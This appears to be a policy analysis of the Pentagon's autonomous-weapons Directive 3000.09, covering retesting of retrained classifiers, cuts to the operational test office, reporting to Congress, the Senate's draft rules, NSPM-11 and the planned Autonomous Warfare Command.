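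It is unclear whether retraining changes an algorithm, partly because the directive does not define "algorithm." The manual's glossary defines it as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. Under that definition, engineers who retrain the munition's classifier run the same algorithm on new data, so the algorithm does not change. However, Section 3 refers to algorithms that engineers reprogram "on new input data," which suggests that retraining does change them. The second reading makes more sense for a safety rule, because retraining changes the weights, which determine what the munition attacks.

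The reference to countermeasures could also lead a service in a hurry to put off a useful correction. The rule covers modified weapons, so if the enemy starts using new netting and the Army leaves the munition unchanged, nothing clearly triggers a new review, although the monitoring clause may call for more tests. If the Army retrains the munition to cope with the netting, the new version may need both reviews.

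Another risk is that many small updates may together change a weapon's behavior considerably, even if each version differs only slightly from the one before. The directive sensibly compares a modified weapon with the version officials approved rather than with the previous version. This comparison requires someone to keep the approved version and its test results.

The service that owns the weapon makes the initial decision on whether an update falls within an earlier approval, because it is responsible for submitting weapons for review. The working group, which Breaking Defense described as a central clearinghouse, advises on this question only when a service asks. The requirement to document why a weapon needs no senior approval covers the four exempt classes, but not decisions about updates. A service could therefore decide that the latest of many updates was minor without documenting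 why.

The three officials could prevent much of this by setting the scope of their initial approval. They could allow the Army to retrain the munition on new pictures of the same kinds of target, as long as the error rate on harvesters stayed below 1% in every type of terrain. They would have to review any other update. The directive permits such conditions but does not require them.

### Weekly updates and slow tests

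Reports from Ukraine describe software updates in cycles of days or weeks. The Army could not repeat its 300 test flights for every update at that pace. At ten flights a day, they would take a month, and weekly updates would produce about four newer versions in that time. Twenty flights would take only two days, but even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

Engineers can run a new network on 10,000 recorded scenes in a few hours. This tests the classifier but not the whole munition, because in flight a wrong answer changes the munition's course and therefore what its camera sees next. A reasonable compromise would be to use recorded scenes and simulation for every update, add a few flights for riskier updates, and repeat the full set every few months. The directive allows this, since it calls for "appropriate" testing after a change and requires automated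 tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. Horowitz argues that the directive's requirements mostly restate those that all weapons must meet. If so, revising the directive would not by itself remove a service's obligation to retest.

There is a good argument that correcting software quickly makes a weapon safer. In a keynote published by SERC (2024), a systems engineering research centre, the operational test director's office predicted that future conflicts will favour the side that can fix and improve its software "most rapidly & reliably." Suppose the Army launches 50 munitions a day and a new enemy decoy causes 5% of them to hit the wrong target. At 2.5 wrong attacks a day, there would be about 38 before a 15-day correction arrived and 150 before a 60-day one. If the faster correction had a fault that caused wrong attacks in 1% of launches, which the longer tests would have caught,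 it would add about 23 over the remaining 45 days. The total would be about 60, compared with 150 under the slower correction.

However, this calculation assumes that the Army keeps launching the munition while it works on the correction. It could instead stop using the munition, or forbid it to fly over farmland, until the tests are complete. That would prevent most or all wrong attacks during those 60 days, but troops would have to do without the weapon. Whether that is better depends on what else they have. Under the manual, testers should also support ways to disengage a weapon automatically or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version works well if an update caused the fault, but it does not help against a new decoy that fools the old version too.

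Critics can also object that correction often starts only after the weapon has attacked something it shouldn't have. The senior review requirement covers behaviours "observed or discovered during future system operations," so the directive provides for some faults appearing in use. Engineers could correct some of these before anyone was hurt. For example, the depot gun's records might show that it tracked a friendly helicopter for three seconds before its crew stopped it. A munition out of radio contact offers fewer such warnings, and the first sign of a fault may well be a strike on a harvester.

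Correcting a fault quickly also helps less the faster the Army uses up its munitions. At 50 launches a day, a correction that takes 15 days arrives after 750 launches. If the Army fires 1,000 munitions on the first night of a war, the correction can reach only those still in storage.

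## Test guidance and test capacity since 2023

Testing each new version of a weapon takes written methods and enough people to apply them. Since 2023 the Pentagon has published detailed methods for testing AI. In May 2025 it ordered the operational test director's office cut by more than half its staff, and by January 2026 it had restored only some of the civilian posts.

### The manual on operational testing

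According to CSIAC (2025), Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what a programme must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. The main binding document on testing AI is DoD Manual 5000.101, in effect since 9 December 2024. It applies to every acquisition pathway and requires test plans to satisfy Directive 3000.09 where the directive applies.

The manual divides a model's data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune its settings with the second. They share the third with the testers to measure how well the trained model performs. Only the testers see the fourth. The third set may come from the same population as the training pictures, so the Army's loitering munition could score well on it and still do badly in another country, as the landmine detectors trained in Italy did. The fourth set must therefore contain unfamiliar scenes as well as familiar ones. It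 must also have no "common instance" with the other three. This rules out identical pictures but perhaps not two frames that a camera recorded a thirtieth of a second apart, so a tester could still end up testing the model on scenes nearly identical to ones it had already seen.

Seif and colleagues had complained that defence testers often work without the developer's data. Under the manual, programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and testers are to help write that access into contracts. A tester who has the training images could see, for example, that none of them shows snow.

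For operating limits, testers must look for conditions that could push a system outside its expected performance, and must justify their conclusions across the full range of use. One method on the manual's list is combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions systematically. Take six kinds of vehicle, five of terrain, four of weather and three of light. They make

6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360

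combinations, more than the munition's 300 test flights could cover. If a fault needs only two conditions together, such as a harvester and snow, 30 well-chosen flights can include every pair. If it needs three, such as a harvester, snow and a farmyard, covering every trio takes at least 120 flights. One flight per combination will expose a fault that always occurs, but it has a 70% chance of missing one that occurs 30% of the time.

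The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. A programme that followed the manual would have to test whether operators could make up for the system's errors, which nobody had done for Patriot before 2003.

The manual requires test strategies to include measures such as precision (the share of reported guns that really are guns) and recall (the share of real guns that the munition finds), but the minimum values come from each programme's own requirements. A munition with 70% precision could therefore pass if its programme required only 65%. The manual does not further define the directive's "sufficient confidence".

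The manual also concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software learns a sequence of choices by trying them and receiving rewards, which is one way to teach a drone to dodge defensive fire. The directive still requires the Army to test such a drone, but the department's main manual on the subject contains no procedure for it.

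### The guidebooks and the AI office's guidance

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components" because outputs are hard to predict, small changes to an input can alter them, and developers change the systems quickly. These factors make it harder to generalise from any one test. The guidebook recommends that testers join a programme early, use mathematical proofs alongside physical tests, and help write testable requirements.

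| Subject | Operational test manual | AI guidebook for developmental tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Get access to it, and keep a separate test set from the developers | Evaluate the datasets as well as the models trained on them |
| Operating limits | Look for conditions that push the system beyond its expected performance | Help shape the plan for how the military will use the system |
| Human-machine teaming | Measure whether users can predict the system and respond to surprises | Test teamwork and "calibrated trust" before the design is costly to change |
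| Retesting | Have triggers for new tests, and watch for data drift | Keep evaluating as developers refine the model |
| Pass mark | Comes from the programme's requirements | Help make those requirements testable |

"Calibrated trust" means that users rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. The guidebook excludes systems whose only AI follows rules that a programmer wrote, because ordinary software tests suffice for those. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions, so a team testing the dodging drone would find limited help here too. The Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems, issued in September, has a section on the directive.

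The Chief Digital and AI Office has its own test strategy frameworks. The AI guidebook's section on them covers four focus areas and recommends actions on how people and systems work together. The manual refers testers to a responsible AI toolkit for the five ethical principles. A programme therefore has many methods available, but it needs someone on staff with the expertise to choose among them.

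The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that testers revise their measures as they learn, because a component's technical performance may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. For example, the munition's classifier might gain three points of precision on recorded pictures while the munition hits no more guns, because the extra correct answers come too late in the dive to change its course.

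The department does not appear to have withdrawn any of these documents. The manual is on its directives website, and its developmental test office still had a page on AI testing online in May 2026. That page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging." Changes are likely, because DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, announced that the operational test office and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

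### The cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test director's office to eliminate every function that was redundant or not required by law. His memo limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel, and ended its contractor support. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 staff at the time, 82 of them civilians.

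GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
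| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The partial recovery was uneven. The cyber programme regained all but one of its posts, but the land area, which would presumably oversee an Army munition or a depot gun, went from 19 posts to five. These figures count authorised posts, whether or not they are filled. The size of the overall cut depends on the starting point. The defence official's figures imply a reduction of a little over half. In a letter of 12 August 2026, lawmakers citing the same audit put the earlier number of authorised civilian posts at 126 and the staff reduction at about 74% (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

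According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025), Hegseth said he made the cut because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and because the change would save $300 million a year. The lawmakers asked in their letter who had calculated the saving. They also complained that by May 2026 the department had given Congress neither a justification for the cut nor the analysis of its effects that Congress had required.

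Critics immediately objected to the cut. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that faulty weapons would eventually waste far more money than the cut saved and would endanger the troops who used them. Congress had created the office in 1983, after failures that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The Project On Government Oversight's fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* pointed out that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise. For testing AI, the contractors' expertise may matter more than the headcount, since few career testers have trained a neural network.

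### Effects on the office's work

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, after growing for most of the previous few years. According to GAO, several factors contributed, so the staff cut does not explain all of the decline. Under the manual, a programme on the list needs the operational test director's approval to depart from the AI test procedures, but the manual names no equivalent approver for other programmes.

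The remaining staff had more to do, even with a shorter list. In May 2025 the office had roughly three programmes on the previous year's list for each authorised civilian post. The ratio was nearly six with 30 posts and 173 programmes, and is about four with 45 posts. The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

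When the contractors' work was stopped, the officers immediately lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes. For about two months, they also had trouble accessing the department's raw test data, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, had managed. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to GAO's findings in the lawmakers' letter. A lower-ranking officer may find it harder to tell a general that a munition needs more testing.

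Much of this evidence comes from people who had just lost colleagues and inherited their work, so they had reason to be critical, but the loss of posts and the interrupted access to data are matters of fact. GAO reported a higher risk of hidden faults but did not report that any particular weapon had failed because of the cut. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

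Oversight is particularly limited in the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding. Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that oversight, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026, however, the test director's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Staff in the director's office feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid some operational tests. An autonomous munition in the middle tier would still need testing under the directive, but in most cases the office would not oversee it. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee these programmes.

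### Annual reports and audits on AI

The March 2026 annual report from the test office, DOT&E, says more about what testers need than about what AI has achieved. It calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities, including ways to imitate enemy weapons that use AI. It acknowledges that live tests across all combat scenarios are not feasible, and recommends simulation that testers continually check against physical trials. Its chapter on resources also calls for recruiting and training people in AI, software and data analysis, less than a year after the office lost two thirds of its authorised civilian posts.

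In December 2025, Congress's auditors at GAO found that the test rules were not fully consistent with four leading practices in product development, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Those practices are to involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital twins (computer models that mirror a particular system and take in data from it), and keep getting feedback from users. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the lawmakers wrote in August 2026 that the department had not addressed any of them.

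The October 2026 survey of ten AI projects was part of a third audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by that February. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all of them are weapons. But the directive relies on monitoring to catch late faults, so the three officials' uncertainty is worrying.

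The Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. A council where the services share information about such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing gap, but its AI office had said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its restructuring.

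That restructuring affects the directive's checks. The 2023 text assigns separate AI testing duties to the Chief Digital and AI Officer and the under secretary for research and engineering. The AI officer reported to the deputy secretary at the time, but has reported to the under secretary since August 2025. This may help the two offices agree on common tools and requirements, but an AI officer who thinks the under secretary's test standards are too weak now has to object to a superior.

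### Reusing tests of counter-drone systems

The counter-drone memo of September 2026 includes a reciprocity rule that covers test results. If another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration, test result or safety measure, approvers must use the existing paperwork to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat, ExecutiveGov reports. An approver who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's defences against small drones. If an approver has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office.

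Reuse can make the evidence stronger as well as cheaper. If the Army and the Navy each fire a depot gun 300 times without hitting a wrong target, pooling the results halves the upper bound on the failure rate, from about 1% to about 0.5%. This works only if both services used the same software in conditions that match those where the gun will be used. Facing "the same threat" is not enough, because bases in Alaska and Arizona may face the same model of drone, but the Arizona tests would reveal little about how well the gun's camera works in snow. The task force adopted standard test guidelines for counter-drone equipment in March, which should at least make it easier to see where two sets of results differ.

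The memo's interim approvals still depend on some test evidence, but they let operators use a system while officials complete longer-term documentation. This is sensible if only forms are missing, but riskier if the missing documents include test results for a season in which the gun has not yet been fired.

Counting delay as a risk is also reasonable in principle. Imagine a depot with a 2% chance of a drone attack each week, waiting eight weeks for winter trials of its gun. The chance of at least one attack in that time is

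1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. A commander ought to know that figure. The other side of the comparison is the chance that the gun will shoot down a friendly helicopter in snow, and the best evidence for it would come from the trials that the commander is thinking of skipping. A risk with a number can easily outweigh one that nobody has measured, even if the second is larger.

The corrected copy dated 5 November does not seem to have changed any of this. The edits that Vincent reports remove references to a particular deputy general counsel and send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. The department has said that the memo does not alter the rules on operating counter-drone systems. The department does not count buying or testing a system as a success until operators can use it lawfully and safely, which includes having the training to do so.

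### The order for standard test methods

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive, also called for standard methods of testing AI across national security agencies. Dated 5 June, it gave the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit the methods. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Two White House officials were to review the methods before any publication, and parts may be classified, so the lack of a public version would not prove that the work was late.

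The memorandum's definition of robustness could strengthen the directive's requirement. The directive requires robustness only "according to design requirements," while the memorandum describes a system that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions." Under the memorandum's definition, the munition's performance in snow would matter even if its designers had planned only for summer. But that definition does not apply to the directive, and it sets no numerical limit on how much performance a system may lose.

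The new methods may be of limited use for weapons. The National Security Agency specialises in intelligence and computer security, and the order specifically mentions "high-security AI systems," so the result could be a good standard for protecting a model from theft or tampering that hardly addresses whether it can tell a harvester from a gun. The memorandum also called for plans for an AI test range within 90 days, subject to funding. For weapons, a test range might be more useful than another set of procedures.

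### Speed and independence

The department has a stronger case for faster testing than its critics sometimes acknowledge. In the traditional sequence of contractor, developmental and operational tests, each stage may repeat work from the one before, and a fault found at the end is expensive to fix. In its annual report, the test office proposes reducing or even eliminating the divisions between these stages and using data from contractors and early field use. GAO's leading practices support a similar approach. A single large test at the end makes little sense for a model that developers retrain every month.

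There is good reason for independent testing, because a contractor wants to sell the munition and a service wants to field it. Both have an incentive to choose favourable test scenes and explain away bad results, perhaps without noticing. The Army evaluator of Patriot's post-war software could not make other commands fix the training problems he had found. An office outside the service, with its own access to the secretary of defense and to Congress, can at least make such a problem hard to ignore.

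These two positions are more compatible than they appear in the argument over staff numbers, but combining them takes more staff time, because testers would join each programme early and follow it through every update instead of arriving for one final trial. If 40 of the 173 programmes on the list contained a learned component, developers retrained each one monthly, and the office spent five working days on the results of each update, the 480 updates a year would take 2,400 working days, or about 11 people working full time. The office has 45 authorised civilian posts for everything it oversees, from submarines to radios. The Pentagon is also setting up a command for autonomous warfare, which will probably add to the demand.

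Automation could shorten the five days, and not every update needs a close look. The office could also use the contractor's data without relying on the contractor's judgment if its own staff had the raw results, chose some of the scenes and kept them secret until the test. The 2024 manual already provides for most of this. But someone in the land warfare area, which has five posts, would still have to notice that the pictures contained no snow.

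## The public record, Congress and the 2026 revision

The Department of Defense wrote the directive, runs the senior reviews and can change the rules, so the directive's force depends a good deal on whether outsiders can see what the department does. The public record contains one clear statement about the reviews, from 2019, and very little since.

### Reviews, waivers and Replicator

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review," according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps the military had not tried to build a weapon that needed the review. The services, which make the initial decision on whether a weapon needs it, may also have classed every candidate as semi-autonomous or defensive, or avoided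 such projects because so many officials thought the directive banned them.

The Pentagon became less open after the 2023 update. Horowitz, who then directed the policy office that receives the requests, told DefenseScoop that summer that the department was always discussing different systems but could not comment on any particular weapon. In September a spokesperson gave the same answer by email. When DefenseScoop asked whether declining to comment was now official policy, the spokesperson did not elaborate or give a reason.

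At a conference in August 2023, a senior Pentagon specialist in autonomy and AI said the department had "started that process" and was putting the new directive's rigour into practice, but added that the subject was "not unclassified." This suggests that at least one review had begun, although "process" could also mean the new working group and its procedures. The department has not published a count of completed reviews, refusals or waivers.

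In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets," as NDTV reported. If that was accurate, the military was not then using any AI weapon that chose its own targets. This is only indirect evidence about approvals, because the military could still have approved such weapons for development, or approved finished ones that it had not yet used. The statement also leaves out older automatic weapons such as Phalanx, which have no learned component.

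The Pentagon would not say whether any drone from Replicator, a programme that Hicks launched in 2023, had gone through senior review. Replicator aimed to field thousands of drones within two years, each cheap enough to lose in combat, so it might have been expected to produce several reviews. Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which is fair, because a drone that a pilot steers to its target needs no senior review. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced the programme, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Even a fraction of that money could pay for many more weapons that need review.

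### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the three officials have approved, how many they have sent back for more tests, or how often the deputy secretary has waived the review. They also cannot see which weapons the services have declared exempt. The services must document those decisions but need not publish them.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Suppose the officials approved the Army's loitering munition for use in deserts but not on farmland, because it sometimes attacked combine harvesters there. If the Army announced the restriction, an enemy would know to park its guns on farms. Test results are even more sensitive, since they would show an enemy which decoys work.

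That argument is much weaker for totals. An enemy would learn little from a yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers, although with only one or two cases a year, an attentive reader might guess which weapons were involved. The Pentagon gave such a total in 2019, and it was zero.

The Pentagon also withholds some unclassified documents. NDTV reports that the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it publicly, and that the latest public edition dates from 2018. According to the new edition, the military may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" to keep up with enemies. Both main versions of Directive 3000.09, by contrast, are public, so readers can compare the department's promises with what they learn about its practice.

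Secrecy makes the waiver for urgent military need harder to defend. If, over five years, the three officials reviewed two weapons and the deputy secretary waived the review for eight others, the exception would have become the norm, and the public could not tell that any waivers had been granted. Troops in combat may not be able to wait for three officials to approve a weapon, but without an expiry date or a later review, nothing requires that weapon to go through the normal review once the emergency is over.

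Auditors could narrow this gap without exposing test data. KJZZ called the Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey of ten AI projects a rare look at how the Pentagon develops such systems. GAO could also examine the files on reviews and waivers, check whether the evidence supported the decisions, and publish only the totals and any general faults.

### What the Pentagon must report to Congress

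Congress has added three reporting duties through the annual defence authorisation acts. Section 251 of the fiscal year 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Section 1066 of the fiscal year 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal year 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

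These duties require the department to inform Congress, but it does not need permission. A committee might learn of a waiver after soldiers already had the weapon. It could still question officials at a hearing, change the law or restrict funding, so a deputy secretary who expected awkward questions might grant fewer waivers. The public benefits only if the committees choose to share what they learn.

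If a notice to a congressional committee said only that the deputy secretary had waived the review for a munition because of urgent need, the committee could count the waiver but would not learn, for example, that the Army had flown only 150 of 300 planned test flights, all in summer. A more useful notice would list the tests completed and postponed, and the date by which the Army expected to finish the postponed tests.

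Congress also has to enforce its own requirements. In August 2026, lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had not delivered the required analysis of the test office cuts by May. A committee can press for a late report, but it may not realize that a waiver notice is missing if it doesn't know about the waiver.

### The Senate committee's bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to go much further and put many of the directive's requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. In the draft, the committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft's only categorical ban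 in this area is on AI making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The table compares the draft, as Liang describes it, with the 2023 directive.

| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Supervision | A condition of some exemptions from senior review | Systems must allow it, with ways to intervene, stop the system or take manual control |
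| Targeting records | Staff must be able to audit technologies and data sources | Systems must keep records of target selection data and logic |
| Senior review | Department policy | Required by law |
| Testing | Must provide "sufficient confidence" | The operational test director must ensure that systems work as anticipated |
| Failures | Monitoring after fielding | A repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

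The supervision clause could have the largest effect. Read literally, it would rule out a munition that flies beyond radio contact and attacks a target it has chosen, because no operator could supervise it or take control. That would be much stricter than the directive, and odd in a bill that encourages autonomous weapons. Congress could clarify whether the ability to stop the weapon before launch, or the munition's own logic for breaking off an attack, would satisfy the clause.

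The testing clause repeats some of the directive's language, requiring systems to function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries." But the test director would have to *ensure* this, a word the Pentagon replaced with "sufficient confidence" in 2023. The director could never approve a weapon with a learned component if the word were taken literally, and would otherwise still have to decide how much confidence is sufficient. Making the director responsible matters more than changing the wording, because the director is independent of the programmes and now oversees only some of them. The draft would add this work while the administration was asking Congress to cut the budget of the director's office by two thirds.

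The incident repository would let the services learn from each other's incidents. If the Army's depot gun tracked a friendly helicopter for three seconds before its crew stopped it, a Navy team with the same software, which might otherwise never hear about it, could test its own gun for the same fault. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the draft would also require the department to report incidents to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. Targeting records would help too, but a munition that destroys itself on impact would have to transmit its record beforehand, and jamming could prevent that.

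The House version gives the Pentagon much more discretion. Liang reports that it requires the department to update its directive and consider many of the issues the Senate draft covers, but with less detail about how to resolve them.

Neither version had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A Senate motion to limit debate and take up the committee's bill had failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, and the full Senate had not returned to it by mid-November. Staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise in the second half of November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the year's defence spending to "get resolved at the same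 time." A dispute over spending could therefore also delay the rules on weapons.

Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not finish work on them by then. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. If the compromise omits his provisions or the bill fails, he will be well placed to propose them again, though the Pentagon would operate under its own rules for at least several more months.

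### The overdue update

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Web searches on 4 December found neither a revised directive nor a report of one, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

The department could have revised the directive without publishing the result, but it would still have to notify the defence committees of the change. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some new rules on military AI may never become public. Nobody can sue over the delay, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government.

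Nobody outside the Pentagon can compare the new testing and review clauses with those of 2023 until a new text appears. The order requires an update that supports "deliberate adoption" of AI, respects the chain of command and fits the memorandum's four policy pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It leaves the Pentagon much discretion, because it does not mention the senior review, the working group or Section 3. The Pentagon could keep all of them or replace the three officials with one, and still claim to have followed the order.

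The assurance pillar offers the most protection for testing. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. A revision that abolished the testing of AI weapons would plainly contradict it. However, the tests must assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, and most of these concern whether a system is secure, works when needed and connects to other systems. Only reliability clearly covers an attack on a harvester, and the memorandum defines it as performance "as required," so whoever writes the requirements decides whether such an attack counts as a failure.

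The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed," but it doesn't specify when that action must be possible. If an operator must be able to correct the system during an attack, a munition out of radio contact isn't controllable. If correction afterwards is enough, the Army could meet the definition by studying the results and retraining the classifier. A revised directive could settle this in a sentence by stating when an operator must be able to act.

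Under the same pillar, no company may be able to disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule seems mainly meant to prevent a supplier from cutting off the military, after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic earlier in the year. It would also stop a contractor from quietly installing a retrained classifier, which would help testers keep track of the version that troops are using.

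The accountability pillar prohibits the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting those obligations. It does not state who is accountable for a wrong attack. CSIS reads the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command, which is close to its wording, but the obligations in that passage concern privacy, civil liberties and the Constitution.

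The other two pillars, adoption and adaptation, encourage speed. Adoption includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but the memorandum does not define "unnecessary," so a programme manager might include winter test flights where a tester would not. Adaptation favours commercial and open-source AI, for which testers may find it harder to get the training data that the Pentagon's manual requires programmes to give them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum cancelled the previous administration's memorandum on the subject but left the 2023 directive in place until the Pentagon replaces it.

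The order also requires an annual review of the directive, rather than the usual review every ten years. Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes quickly, and a review need not lead to a change. But they could create a problem for weapons that take longer than a year to develop. Suppose the officials approve the munition's test plan in 2027 and receive the results in 2030, after three annual reviews. If each review changed the definition of robustness, the Army might have spent three years gathering evidence for a standard that no longer applied. The revision could avoid this by stating which version governs a weapon already in development, with an exception for serious safety faults.

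### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has not yet updated the directive, but it is building an organisation to buy and use more of the weapons the directive covers. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counted it as the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct operations. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service would also set up its own component under the command.

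A team called Project Agincourt has a year to turn the plan into a working headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule its leaders issued on 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress about new powers by the end of the month, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces. The statement Vincent quotes does not mention testing, though a one-sentence mission rarely covers such things.

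It is unclear how much of this needs a new law. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did when he re-established Space Command in 2019. The second account seems more convincing because it has a recent precedent. The commander would still need Senate confirmation, and the power to run a separate budget and buy weapons may require legislation. According to the November memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

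The Senate committee's draft includes a similar body, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line and operational test authority. National Law Review notes that only the Senate version contains the provision, and Greenberg Traurig lists it among the differences negotiators had not resolved.

Testers within the command would work beside the crews who use the weapons and could test an update within days of its arrival. The services already conduct many of their own tests, so the arrangement would not be unusual. But if the testers found that the munition attacked harvesters, they would have to report it to a commander whose mission is to build such forces rapidly. Soldiers would complain if the munition missed enemy guns, but nobody in the command would complain on the farmer's behalf. The bill would be safer if it required the testers to send their raw results to the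 operational test director, or let the director block a favourable report.

The Pentagon's current plan already combines some of these roles. National Law Review names a joint task force for autonomous warfare as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. The office that leads Project Agincourt will also try a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

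The 2023 directive assigns verification, validation and testing to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies because they develop weapons. That list would not cover a new command that bought its own weapons. The directive's general requirements would still apply to the command, as they do to every part of the department, but a revision should name it among the organisations that must do the testing and submit weapons for review.

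The Army's schedule is another reason to settle the rules soon. On 1 October it ordered faster work on autonomous fires, combat vehicles and other systems that it wants to field by fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028. Any of these weapons that chose its own targets would need both senior reviews within two years, unless it was exempt or received a waiver. Project Agincourt's staff and the Army's engineers are planning around a directive that the Pentagon is supposed to have replaced already.

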